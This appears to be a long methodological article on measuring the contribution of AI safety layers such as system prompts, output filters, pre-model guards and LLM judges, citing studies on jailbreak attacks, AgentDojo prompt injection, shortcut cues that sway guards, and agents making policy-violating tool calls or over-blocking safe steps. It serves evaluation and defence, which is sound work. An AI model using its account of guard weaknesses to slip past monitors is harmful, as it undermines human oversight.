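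The result does not hold for every stack. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a stack built from public classifiers, about half of the uncertain cases were attacks and the rules released more of them. Switching the layer off and overwriting its verdicts then had effects of similar size. Testers rarely report enough to show which situation applies. In the researchers' survey of 19 layered defences, testers measured contributions by removing or isolating layers in 16, but fully stated what happened to the removed layer's cases in only one.

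### A search through 48 combinations

Abdulkadir's study tested every combination of five safeguards on a frozen Mistral-7B-Instruct. Four are short pieces of system prompt, each either included or left out. Two warn against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules, and two forbid malicious code. The fifth is a filter that can be off, block exchanges that a classifier scores at 0.5 or more, or block only those at 0.8 or more. That makes 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations. In each one, the model answered 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests, and the same classifier rated the responses.

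When the model had no safeguards, the classifier rated 48% of its responses to malicious-code requests as harmful, along with 98% of those to jailbreaks and 42% of those to harmless requests. The lowest rates across the 48 combinations were 38%, 88% and 16% respectively, but no combination achieved all three. The 16% came from the 0.5 filter with both jailbreak warnings and one of the malicious-code warnings. Two combinations reached 38% on malicious code, and one of them was the 0.8 filter with no safety prompt.

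That last result is odd. The 0.5 filter without a safety prompt scored 44%, yet a filter that blocks from 0.8 can never block more of the same answers than one that blocks from 0.5. The difference is probably chance, because the model wrote new answers for each combination, with some randomness, and the gap is only three requests out of 50. Abdulkadir named the 0.8 setting "strict" and the 0.5 setting "mild", which makes the oddity easy to miss.

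A factorial offers a way round this, because each filter setting appears with all the prompt combinations. Averaging over them puts the settings in the expected order:

| Responses rated harmful, averaged over prompt combinations | Malicious code | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 98% | 39% |
| Filter from 0.8 (15 of 16 combinations) | 47% | 92% | 28% |
| Filter from 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 23% |

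The prompts had much less effect than the filter. Without a filter, the 15 combinations with at least one warning averaged 50% on malicious code, slightly worse than the 48% without warnings. Abdulkadir concludes that prompts and filtering together worked better on harmless requests than filtering alone. With the 0.5 filter, however, the combinations with warnings averaged 23%, compared with 22% for the filter alone. The filter added about a tenth of a second to responses that took roughly eight seconds.

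Even the filter's contribution is uncertain, because the same classifier filtered the responses and scored them, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. The 0.5 filter substituted a refusal for every response that the classifier had scored at 0.5 or more, yet the classifier still rated 90% of the final responses to jailbreaks as harmful. Either the scoring used a lower cut-off or the classifier rated the refusals as harmful, perhaps because it read them together with the jailbreak. The rate for harmless requests is also hard to interpret, because blocking a harmless answer could improve the rate.

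Abdulkadir also tried an automatic search, which tested 24 combinations on 10 prompts from each set and then retested the best five on all 50. It took roughly an eighth as long as the full grid and found settings about as good as the grid's best. Such a search is useful for choosing a configuration, but it tests too few combinations to show how much each layer contributed. Choosing the best configuration on the same prompts used to score it also tends to overstate its performance.

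### The same guard before and after the model

A guard in front of the model reads only the request, while one behind it can also read the answer. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) placed the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, both before and after three models: Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. Because the classifier is the same, a difference between the arms comes from its position and what it can read there. The attacks were jailbreak prompts that automated tools wrote from 50 harmful aims.

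The guard caught only 71.6% of prompts from the attack tool AutoDAN when it was placed in front of Llama-3-70B. Guards behind the model generally missed fewer attacks, but they could check an answer only once it was complete. Detecting an attack took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds in front of the model and up to 334 seconds behind Qwen1.5-72B. Guards in both positions handled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

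The researchers' own design is a compromise in which a very small model quickly writes 20 draft answers for the guard to read before the main model starts. The guard blocks the request if it flags more than 15% of the drafts. With one of the small models, this design missed an average of 32.4% fewer attacks than the guard in front and 17.4% fewer than the guard behind, and it took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. The reductions varied widely by attack. Compared with the guard in front, the reduction was 57% for one attack tool and under 8% for AutoDAN.

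These figures describe the guard more than the whole system. Cai and colleagues counted a miss whenever the guard let a jailbreak prompt through, whatever the model then said. They would count a miss even if the model refused and the guard behind it correctly judged the refusal safe, which could make that guard look worse than it is.

The comparison also lacks an arm with the guard in both positions, so it can't show how much a second guard would add. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used Jev in both positions, but they reported no arm with the answer check alone. They had already scored all 774 answers that the model did not refuse, so they could add that arm without running anything again.

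### What system cards publish

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results with and without one layer, the claude.ai system prompt. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that received harmful help was about 91% lower for Fable 5.1 and 60% lower for Opus 5.

Each comparison measures the prompt's effect with the other layers in one fixed state, so it does not show whether the filters would have caught the same requests without the prompt. If they would have, the prompt adds little to the finished product, however large its effect in the test. For hacking requests, separating the effects of the prompt and Fable 5.1's probe and classifier would take eight arms, one for each on-off combination, but the published comparison varies only the prompt.

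Other figures in system cards can be mistaken for results from a bare-model arm. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, some helpful-only, and for many dangerous-capability tests it used the highest score from any version. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating what a model can do, but the highest score may not come from the released weights, so it cannot serve as the baseline for the released product.

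## Could something other than the safeguard explain the difference?

The result can mislead even when the model stays the same and the tester switches on only one layer. A safeguard adds more to the system than its safety content, and the way the tester picked the items or wrote the safeguard can produce an improvement by itself. Interleaving the arms protects against changes in the model, but not against these problems, a faulty scoring method, or a simulated user who behaves differently in each arm.

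### Extra text can change the answers

Besides safety instructions, a system prompt adds length, headings or bullet points, and a general request for care, any of which might change the model's answers. To control for this, the tester uses a placebo safeguard that resembles the real prompt in length and form but lacks its safety content. The tester runs the model with no added prompt, with the placebo and with the real prompt, then attributes only the difference between the last two results to the safety content.

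In the invented example, the system prompt alone cut fulfilled harmful requests by 40, from 80 to 40. If a placebo prompt cut them to 70, the extra text would account for 10 of that reduction and the safety content for the other 30.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, ran this comparison on a real safety prompt. Four models answered medical questions, many with important details missing. An LLM judge (a language model used to score answers) rated an answer unsafe if it gave a firm diagnosis or treatment without enough evidence. The safety prompt gave the model four headings and told it not to commit when the evidence fell short. The headings were for the evidence present, the evidence missing, whether the evidence was sufficient, and the answer. The placebo kept the headings but dropped that instruction,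 and a fourth prompt kept them and told the model to commit.

| Prompt | Answers rated unsafe, of 480 |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 46.7% |
| Four headings only (placebo) | 37.7% |
| Four headings and an instruction to hold back | 22.9% |
| Four headings and an instruction to commit | 79.8% |

The headings lowered the unsafe rate by 9.0 percentage points and the instruction lowered it by another 14.8, so about 38% of the benefit came from the headings. Without the placebo, the full 23.8-point drop would have seemed to come from the instruction. Afrasyab also reports that the two reductions add up to the full effect, but this isn't evidence for the split, because the placebo's unsafe rate cancels out of the sum whatever its value.

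This placebo still included an instruction to state whether the information was sufficient, which nudges the model towards caution. The share due to layout alone could therefore be smaller than 38%.

In many studies, the neutral condition has no added text. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested AI agents with a 48-word safety instruction at the end of the system prompt, with nothing there, and with a 40-word instruction to use tools freely. This design suits the study's question of whether agents still make forbidden tool calls when told to be careful, but it is less suited to measuring what the safety instruction contributed. Comparing the safety instruction with no instruction combines the effect of its content with the effect of adding 48 words. Comparing it with the other instruction matches the length fairly well, but that instruction encourages the opposite behavior and would exaggerate the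 difference. A neutral instruction of about 48 words would avoid both problems.

### Replacing a message with neutral text

An empty arm and a placebo arm can give noticeably different results, as Zhu (2026) found in *SwarmSafe-Delta* when testing messages between agents. In teams of four agents, a coordinator recommended an action and an executor chose whether to check the prerequisites and then act, act at once, or do nothing. Acting at once broke a policy if, for example, nobody had approved the operation. Zhu generated each recommendation once and stored it, then gave the executor the original message, no message (the empty arm), or neutral text in the same format (the placebo arm).

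| Message to the executor | Policy violations | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral text (placebo) | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |

A placebo message with no useful content made the executor more willing to act, which had both good and bad effects. The original message's effect on violations was 20.3 points when compared with no message and 16.4 points when compared with the placebo. The 16.4-point figure is the better estimate of the content's effect.

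In a follow-up, Zhu replaced 959 messages with neutral text of the same word count. Violations fell from 22.7% to 6.3%, so message length cannot explain most of the harm. Almost all of the drop came from cases where the coordinator had recommended acting immediately. The analysis is exploratory because Zhu planned it after seeing earlier results, but it agrees closely with the main experiment.

The message in these experiments caused harm, but the method works equally well for testing a safeguard meant to prevent it. Zhu also tested two safeguards, one telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence and the other telling it to check prerequisites first. They lowered violations by 9.4 and 8.9 points, respectively, but the executor also completed fewer harmless tasks with each. Zhu compared them with fresh runs of the original prompt but not with a placebo instruction, so some of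 the effect could come from adding any instruction at all.

### Beat the baseline, then the placebo

Research on code repair offers a rule for using a placebo. When a model writes a program that fails a test, developers often show it the error and ask it to try again. The second attempt may succeed because of the error information, or simply because the model got another try with a differently arranged prompt. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) used a preregistered experiment, with rules written down in advance, to separate these explanations. Retries with the error information had to solve more tasks than a baseline, and then more than a placebo with the same layout. If they beat only the baseline, the improvement would be attributed to the form of the prompt.

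İşcan gave a small frozen model 40 hard programming tasks and four attempts at each. The model passed the visible tests on 10 tasks with real error information and on 12 with the placebo. Under the rules, real information counted as helpful only if the model passed at least five more tasks with it than with the placebo, so it did not qualify. This doesn't prove that error information is useless, because a difference of two tasks out of 40 could easily be chance, and İşcan did not test whether the two prompts were equivalent.

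Another placebo in the study, which safety testers could copy, was genuine error information from a different task. It looks exactly like the relevant information but does not apply. The safety equivalent would be a prompt full of firm rules about something irrelevant, such as returning library books. If the model refuses as many harmful requests with this prompt as with the real safety prompt, its caution comes from the prompt's tone.

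Placebos can also be badly made. İşcan's first version removed the description of the programming task along with the error information, which would have made the real prompt look good by comparison. İşcan caught the mistake in a pilot run, but even the corrected version did not exactly match the real prompt's length. A tester should check that the model can still do its ordinary work with the placebo in place, and should report any remaining differences in length or wording.

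An output filter needs no such placebo, because it adds nothing to what the main model reads.

### Items chosen because they failed

Testers often concentrate on the requests that the model got wrong, since these leave the most room for improvement. Suppose that each of the 400 harmful requests in the invented example has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer on any run. About 80 will get one on the first run. If the tester reruns only those 80, with no safeguard, about 16 (20%) will get a harmful answer again. A useless safeguard switched on for the second run would therefore seem to have fixed about 64 of the 80 failures.

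Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When items are picked for their extreme results, those results are extreme partly by chance, and that chance does not carry over to the next measurement. The model has not become any safer. About 64 of the other 320 requests would fail on the second run and bring the total back to 80, but a tester who reran only the earlier failures would miss them.

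The size of the problem depends on how consistently each item fails. If item i fails with probability pᵢ on every run, independently of the other runs, the expected number of items that fail twice is

Σᵢ pᵢ²

If each of 400 items fails 20% of the time, about 80 fail on the first run and about 16 of those fail again on the second (400 × 0.04). If 80 items always fail and the rest never do, all 80 fail again and there is no regression to the mean. If 100 items fail 70% of the time and the other 300 fail once in thirty runs, about 80 still fail on the first run, and about 49 of those fail again. Most prompts in Larsen's study got the same label on every run, so the effect on a real safety test would probably be smaller than when every item is equally likely to fail, but the tester has to rerun the baseline to measure it.

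*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen model that controlled a simulated robot arm. When the arm seemed to stall, a small trained program called a corrector briefly took over, then handed back control. The researchers ran each starting scene once with the corrector and twice without it, to measure how much the results varied between runs without the corrector.

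| Task | Failures that succeeded on a plain rerun | Failures that succeeded with the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| Rotate a QR code | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Place one object to the left of another | 20.8% | 22.5% |
| Place one object to the right of another | 21.5% | 21.5% |

The corrector seemed to rescue about 41% of the failures on the QR-code task, but rerunning them without it rescued slightly more. Only the hammer task showed a real benefit. Subtracting the plain rerun's rescue rate on that task left 20.4 percentage points, about a third of the apparent rate. Across all the hammer runs, including those that had succeeded at first, the corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 points.

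Sheng and colleagues also checked whether a simpler intervention would have worked. Pausing the arm changed success on the hammer task by less than two points, so an interruption alone was not enough. Moving the arm back to an earlier position at a fixed time raised success by 15.3 points, with no detectable difference from the trained corrector, though they could not consistently show that the two were equivalent. For a safety filter, a similar check would compare an expensive classifier with a short list of banned words.

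Zhu's follow-up shows the same problem in an agent test. Removing the coordinator's message eliminated 209 of the 218 original violations (96%). But 31 new violations appeared in previously clean cases, so the total fell by only 82%, to 40. Some of the new violations may be due to chance, since the agent's action changed in 14 of 192 cases when Zhu repeated identical input.

The simplest remedy is to choose the items before seeing any baseline results and to keep all of them in the analysis. A tester who wants to concentrate on failures should use the first run only to select items, then run the baseline again alongside the safeguard and compare those two runs. In the invented example, the new baseline run would have about 16 failures among the 80 requests, and so would a run with a useless safeguard. This comparison is fair, but because it covers only the selected items, it cannot detect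 failures that the safeguard introduces on requests the model had handled well.

A benchmark can have this problem if its makers kept only the items that one model failed. Anyone testing a safeguard on that model needs to measure a new baseline rather than reuse the failure rate from when the makers chose the items.

### Safeguards tuned on the test items

People usually write a safety prompt by trying it, reading the failures and revising it. If they do this on the test items, the final score overstates how well the prompt would work on other requests. At the extreme, they could write a separate rule for each of the 80 harmful requests that the model fulfilled. The model alone is not tuned to the test items, so the bias always favours the safeguard.

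The usual remedy is a held-out set, a group of items that nobody uses while building the safeguard. Results are often weaker on these items. In tests of Sheng and colleagues' robot system, success over the four tasks rose by an average of 6.9 points on development scenes, but by 3.9 on new scenes with the same settings. Chance may account for part of the drop, but a team that stopped after the development round would have reported nearly twice the effect.

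Setting aside a random part of the data may not be enough, because the two parts can be very similar. If a test has ten requests about making the same poison, a random split will probably put some in each part, and a rule written for one request will catch the others.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how the split between training and test data affects a probe's score. Fomin combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained activation probes to tell the two apart. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others, the AUROC was 0.912. The harmless prompt outscored the malicious one in about 3 of every 1,000 pairs under the first split and 88 of every 1,000 under the second.

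Part of that drop could come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six with their own official test sets. Three other models showed a similar overall gap, and the usual fixes, such as reweighting the training data, did not close it.

A probable reason for the gap is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so recognising a prompt's source was enough to label it. A classifier trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which remained when Fomin looked only at datasets containing both kinds of prompt.

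Text instructions can pick up such patterns too. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are written instructions that an agent produces from its own past attempts. One skill for multiple-choice mathematics raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 6.60 points on the 53 questions that shared a recurring correct answer option and lowered it by 4.93 points on the other 71, so the average effect was almost exactly zero. Jin and colleagues built the skill only from training questions, but the shortcut still worked on part of the test because those questions came from the same benchmark and had the same pattern.

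A better held-out set therefore differs from the development set in topic or source. In the invented example, a team could write its prompt using requests about drugs and weapons, then test it on requests about fraud and hacking. It should split the harmless requests the same way and keep reworded versions of a request in the same set. Fomin could test on each dataset in turn because a probe can be retrained from scratch. A hand-written safeguard needs test items its author has never seen, because the author can't forget the items they have read.

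The team should also wait until the safeguard is final before looking at the held-out results. If it revises the prompt after seeing them, those items become development items, and it needs new held-out items.

### Cues that give away the label

A test set can contain cues that let a guard pick out the harmful items without understanding the harm. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) looked for such cues in records of AI agents using tools. In each record, a guard had to decide whether to block the agent's next action. The records came from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test that places the attacker's text between tags labelled "INFORMATION".

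This marker appeared in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Blocking every marked step would therefore catch all the unsafe actions and wrongly block 37% of the safe ones, without assessing the actions themselves. Tool names predicted which steps were unsafe even better. The researchers made a lookup table that recorded whether each tool's steps were mostly safe or unsafe. It scored 0.901 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe steps a guard catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. When they tested the table on a domain excluded from its data, such as banking, the score fell to 0.495. Most tools in the new domain were not in the table, and it caught none of the unsafe steps that used them.

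Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the marker and only 0.4% of those without it. This gap alone doesn't show that the guard relied on the marker, because the steps also differed in what the user had asked for and what the agent had done. To isolate the marker's effect, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 steps that all contained it, half of them safe and half unsafe, and fixed the list before running the guard on any edited versions.

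The researchers tested each step in five conditions. The first was the original. The second renamed the marker "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT" but left the enclosed text unchanged. The third replaced the tool names with meaningless codes but kept the tools' descriptions, and the fourth combined both edits. The fifth was a formatting placebo that changed only the spaces and line breaks around the data. Haiku judged every version three times, in interleaved order, for a total of 960 calls. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna.

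| Edit | Change in steps blocked by Haiku | Change in steps blocked by Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Marker renamed | −8.33 points | 0.00 points |
| Tool names replaced with codes | +11.46 points | +1.04 points |
| Spacing changed (placebo) | −1.56 points | +1.04 points |

When made together, the two edits largely cancelled each other out, lowering Haiku's blocking by 2.60 points, which was within the range expected from chance.

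The placebo, which added only a few spaces, tested whether Haiku would react to any change in the input, however trivial. If the spaces had moved its decisions by 8 or 11 points, there would be no reason to single out the wording of the marker and the tool names as the cause. The spaces had little effect, and after subtracting it the changes were still −6.77 and +13.02 points, with 95% ranges that excluded zero. Because the placebo did not change any words, it cannot show how Haiku would react to an equally large change of wording elsewhere in the record.

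Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every condition, so only its false alarms changed. It blocked about 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with the new marker and 76% with coded tool names. Its overall accuracy was 73%, 82% and 62% respectively, although these labels should not affect how well a guard works. A team measuring how often this guard blocks safe steps could therefore get very different results from the same 64 steps.

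Demirkiran and Ernstberger could not establish that Haiku was using a false shortcut. The new marker states more plainly that the text comes from an untrusted source, which is useful information, and a meaningless tool name may be a legitimate warning sign. Nobody independently checked whether the original labels were still correct for the edited steps. The 64 steps were not a random sample, and the researchers picked Haiku because it had shown the strongest link with the marker of the seven guards.

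The results for other guards are also evidence against a general conclusion. In the original records, Luna had blocked marked safe steps about 10 points more often than unmarked ones, but renaming the marker made no difference to it on average. A compressed version of TS-Guard, a purpose-built guard, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps. A gap in existing records may therefore have another cause, which is a reason to run a paired test on that guard.

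Testers can look for cues in their own items before adding any safeguard. In the invented example, they could try to separate the 400 harmful requests from the 400 harmless ones using only length, punctuation or a few common words. If such a rule works well, they can rewrite both sets in the same style, or edit the cue and see whether the safeguard's decisions change more than they do after a placebo edit.

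## Did behaviour change, or only the way it was scored?

A safeguard can improve a safety score without making the system safer. Usually a keyword rule or an LLM judge labels each test answer, for example as "fulfilled" or "refused". If the safeguard makes answers easier or harder to label correctly, the baseline and the protected system will get different scores even when users receive the same amount of harmful help.

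### Standard refusals and empty answers

The simplest scoring rule searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any answer without one as a fulfilment. In the invented example, the model alone refuses 320 of the 400 harmful requests. Suppose it words 40 of those refusals in ways the rule misses, for instance by steering the user towards a helpline. The rule then counts 120 fulfilments instead of 80. Now suppose the tester adds a filter that only detects refusals and replaces each one with a standard message. The rule then recognises all 320 refusals and its count drops to 80, so the filter seems to have stopped 40 harmful answers when it has stopped none.

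Some filters block an answer by returning nothing, so the tester has to decide how to count empty answers. The full stack in the invented example refuses 60 harmless requests, 40 more than the model alone. Suppose 40 of the 60 refusals are empty answers and the scoring script drops them as errors. The false-refusal rate becomes 20 out of 360, or 5.6%, which is close to the 5% for the model alone and hides the main drawback of the safeguards. A blocked answer should count as a refusal, since the user got no help, and a log of the filter's decisions lets the tester tell blocked answers from failed connections.

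### Six models and three scaffolds

Software around a model can also change the question before the model reads it. Gringras measured how much this matters in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, revised in October 2026. The study tested scaffolds, not safeguards, but it used the same design, in which each model answered the same items directly and inside three scaffolds.

- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad.
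- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model looks for unsafe, biased, flattering or false statements in the answer, and the first copy may then revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls called workers answer them, and a final call, the reducer, combines their answers.

The six models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and a program read the chosen option. BBQ tests social bias, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and the third tests whether a model flatters users by agreeing with them. The fourth benchmark combined 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, 125 of which the model should refuse. Gemini 3 Flash judged those answers.

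Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Of the excluded answers, 2,000 had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and 625 were empty, usually because the model had reached the limit on answer length.

On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within a 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

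### Where the answer options went

Under map-reduce, scores fell most on multiple-choice questions. The TruthfulQA score dropped from 83.5% to 64.2%, while the score on the open-ended XSTest and OR-Bench prompts rose by 8.4 points. To find out why, Gringras recorded what each part of the scaffold received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but were passed to none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers. Most workers were therefore answering an open-ended question, and the reducer had to use their answers to choose among options those workers had not seen.

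Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions:

| Safe answers, of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The restored options may not explain the whole recovery, because the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options and this arm ran separately from the others. Longer reasoning probably did not cause the original fall. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

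Running these benchmarks through this scaffold lowers the scores, but the drop is weak evidence of how biased or truthful the models are. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave DeepSeek 60 BBQ questions without answer options, and the judge rated every answer safe.

Other changes in the study do look like changes in behaviour. Gringras ran BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in how forcefully they told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points compared with a plain run. The most forceful lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Even when the passage gave the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Every version used the same number of calls, so the instructions must have caused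 most of the change.

### The same question in two formats

To measure the effect of format directly, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, for 4,400 answers in total.

| Safe or correct answers | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting flattery | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
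| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

On the three safety benchmarks, changing only the format moved the score by about 5 to 20 points. The total safety gain in the invented example is 15 points, so a safeguard that changed the format could produce an effect of similar size. The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted flattery most often in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus led in the open-ended version (75.0% against 60.0%).

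One possible reason is that multiple choice shows the model the flattering answer. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps include any difference between the two scoring methods. A safeguard study can avoid the problem by using one format in every arm and checking what text reaches the model.

### Keywords against a judge

An earlier version of Gringras's study used keywords to detect refusals, although the registered plan was to use an LLM judge. The revised version follows the plan and compares the two methods on 11,622 answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

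Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. A measure of how far DeepSeek's refusals had weakened fell by 14.2 points when scored by keywords but rose by 3.6 when scored by the judge. The apparent rate of information leaking through the scaffolds' separate calls was 39.3% by keywords and 4.4% by the judge. Only the finding that map-reduce reduced over-refusal was nearly the same under both methods, at 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge. Gringras explains that keyword rules can mistake an agent's long reasoning for partial compliance. An arm that makes answers longer would then look less safe regardless of their content.

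Programs that read multiple-choice answers need checking too. Gringras compared raw answers with their scores and found that a faulty search pattern had produced a false 48-point gap between scaffolds. Under map-reduce, the program could not extract an option from 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers. Counting these as unsafe gives a fall of 14.7 points, while leaving them out gives a fall of 10.7. Publishing both figures shows how much this choice affects the result.

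### What the scaffold study can support

As mentioned earlier, Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions, and this came from the flattery questions. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted flattery fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama. Across the five models tested, the average barely moved, from 33.8% to 34.2%.

The sub-questions may explain part of this. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were flattering, compared with 60.3% otherwise. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned them, compared with about a quarter of Llama's. This is only a correlation, and Gringras had not planned the analysis in advance.

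Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score that combines the four benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The score could therefore be useless or very good, so Gringras advises against using it to decide whether to release a model.

The study has an unusual conflict of interest, which Gringras discusses at length. Opus 4.6 was the main tool for building the test software and also one of the models tested. The software might suit Opus better than the other models, for example in how it formats prompts or extracts answers. With Opus excluded from the results, the fall under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the other scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Gringras says an independent team should repeat the work with software built using another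 model.

The scaffolds were also simple, without web search, and the models date from February 2026. The benchmarks cover bias, flattery, truthfulness and refusals, but not dangerous capabilities or deception. An earlier Claude model wrote the flattery questions, which could have helped or hurt Opus. Humans did not rescore the open-ended answers in the format experiment, so the judge may have been too lenient on some benchmarks.

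### How well LLM judges score safety

LLM judges usually avoid the crude mistakes of keyword rules, but their reliability varies widely. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two LLM judges and three people rated 80 examples. Agreement between the judges and the people on whether a final response was unsafe had a kappa of 0.741. Across the study's measures, the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

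At the other extreme, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open models as judges on about 280,000 responses from 15 benchmarks. All three gave the same label on only about 22% of responses, and pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 53%. This may be partly because two of the judges were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A majority vote hides this disagreement unless the researchers report it, as they did here.

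A judge's reliability also depends on what it is judging, so one that works well for one of a study's outcomes may be poor for another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested conversations with deluded or distressed users, three judges agreed well with people on safety (0.74 to 0.86 on a scale similar to kappa) but less well on empathy (0.17 to 0.57).

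Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share a bias and make the same mistakes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and combining more judges did not bring the labels closer to the clinicians'.

Even on one task, the choice of second judge can change how reliable the first one looks. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to check Gemini's labels on XSTest and OR-Bench, and the kappa was 0.857 over 3,451 records. When GPT-5.2 rescored a much smaller sample, weighted towards long answers, the kappa on prompts from these two benchmarks was 0.493. The samples differ too much to show which check is more accurate. Both checks compare one model with another, so human labels are needed to measure how often the judge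 is wrong.

### A protocol for scoring

The judge should not know which arm an answer came from. The tester can shuffle the answers and show the judge only the user's request and the final answer, without the safety prompt or the filter's verdict. Before sending answers to the judge, Gringras also removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. Hiding the arm completely is sometimes impossible, because a filter's standard refusal reveals that a filter was on.

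All arms need the same version of the judge, the same instructions and the same rule for counting empty or unreadable answers. The provider might update the judge, so the tester should score all arms together instead of reusing old labels for the baseline. The judge should also be a different model from any classifier in the stack. Otherwise the classifier removes exactly the answers the judge would have marked as harmful, and the harmful answers that both miss are never counted.

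People should then label a random sample of answers from each arm, including answers the judge marked safe. They should not see which arm an answer came from or the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended products were really in a catalogue, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. The study acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards the judge's.

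### Correcting for the judge's errors

The human labels give two numbers for the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it correctly passes. If θ is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate p that the judge reports will on average be

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

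θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

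Suppose the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both arms:

| Invented example, of 400 harmful requests | Model alone | Full stack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly fulfilled | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Fulfilments that the judge flags | 72 | 18 | −54 |
| Refusals that the judge wrongly flags | 16 | 19 | +3 |
| Total flagged | 88 (22%) | 37 (9.25%) | −51 |
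| After correction | 80 (20%) | 20 (5%) | −60 |

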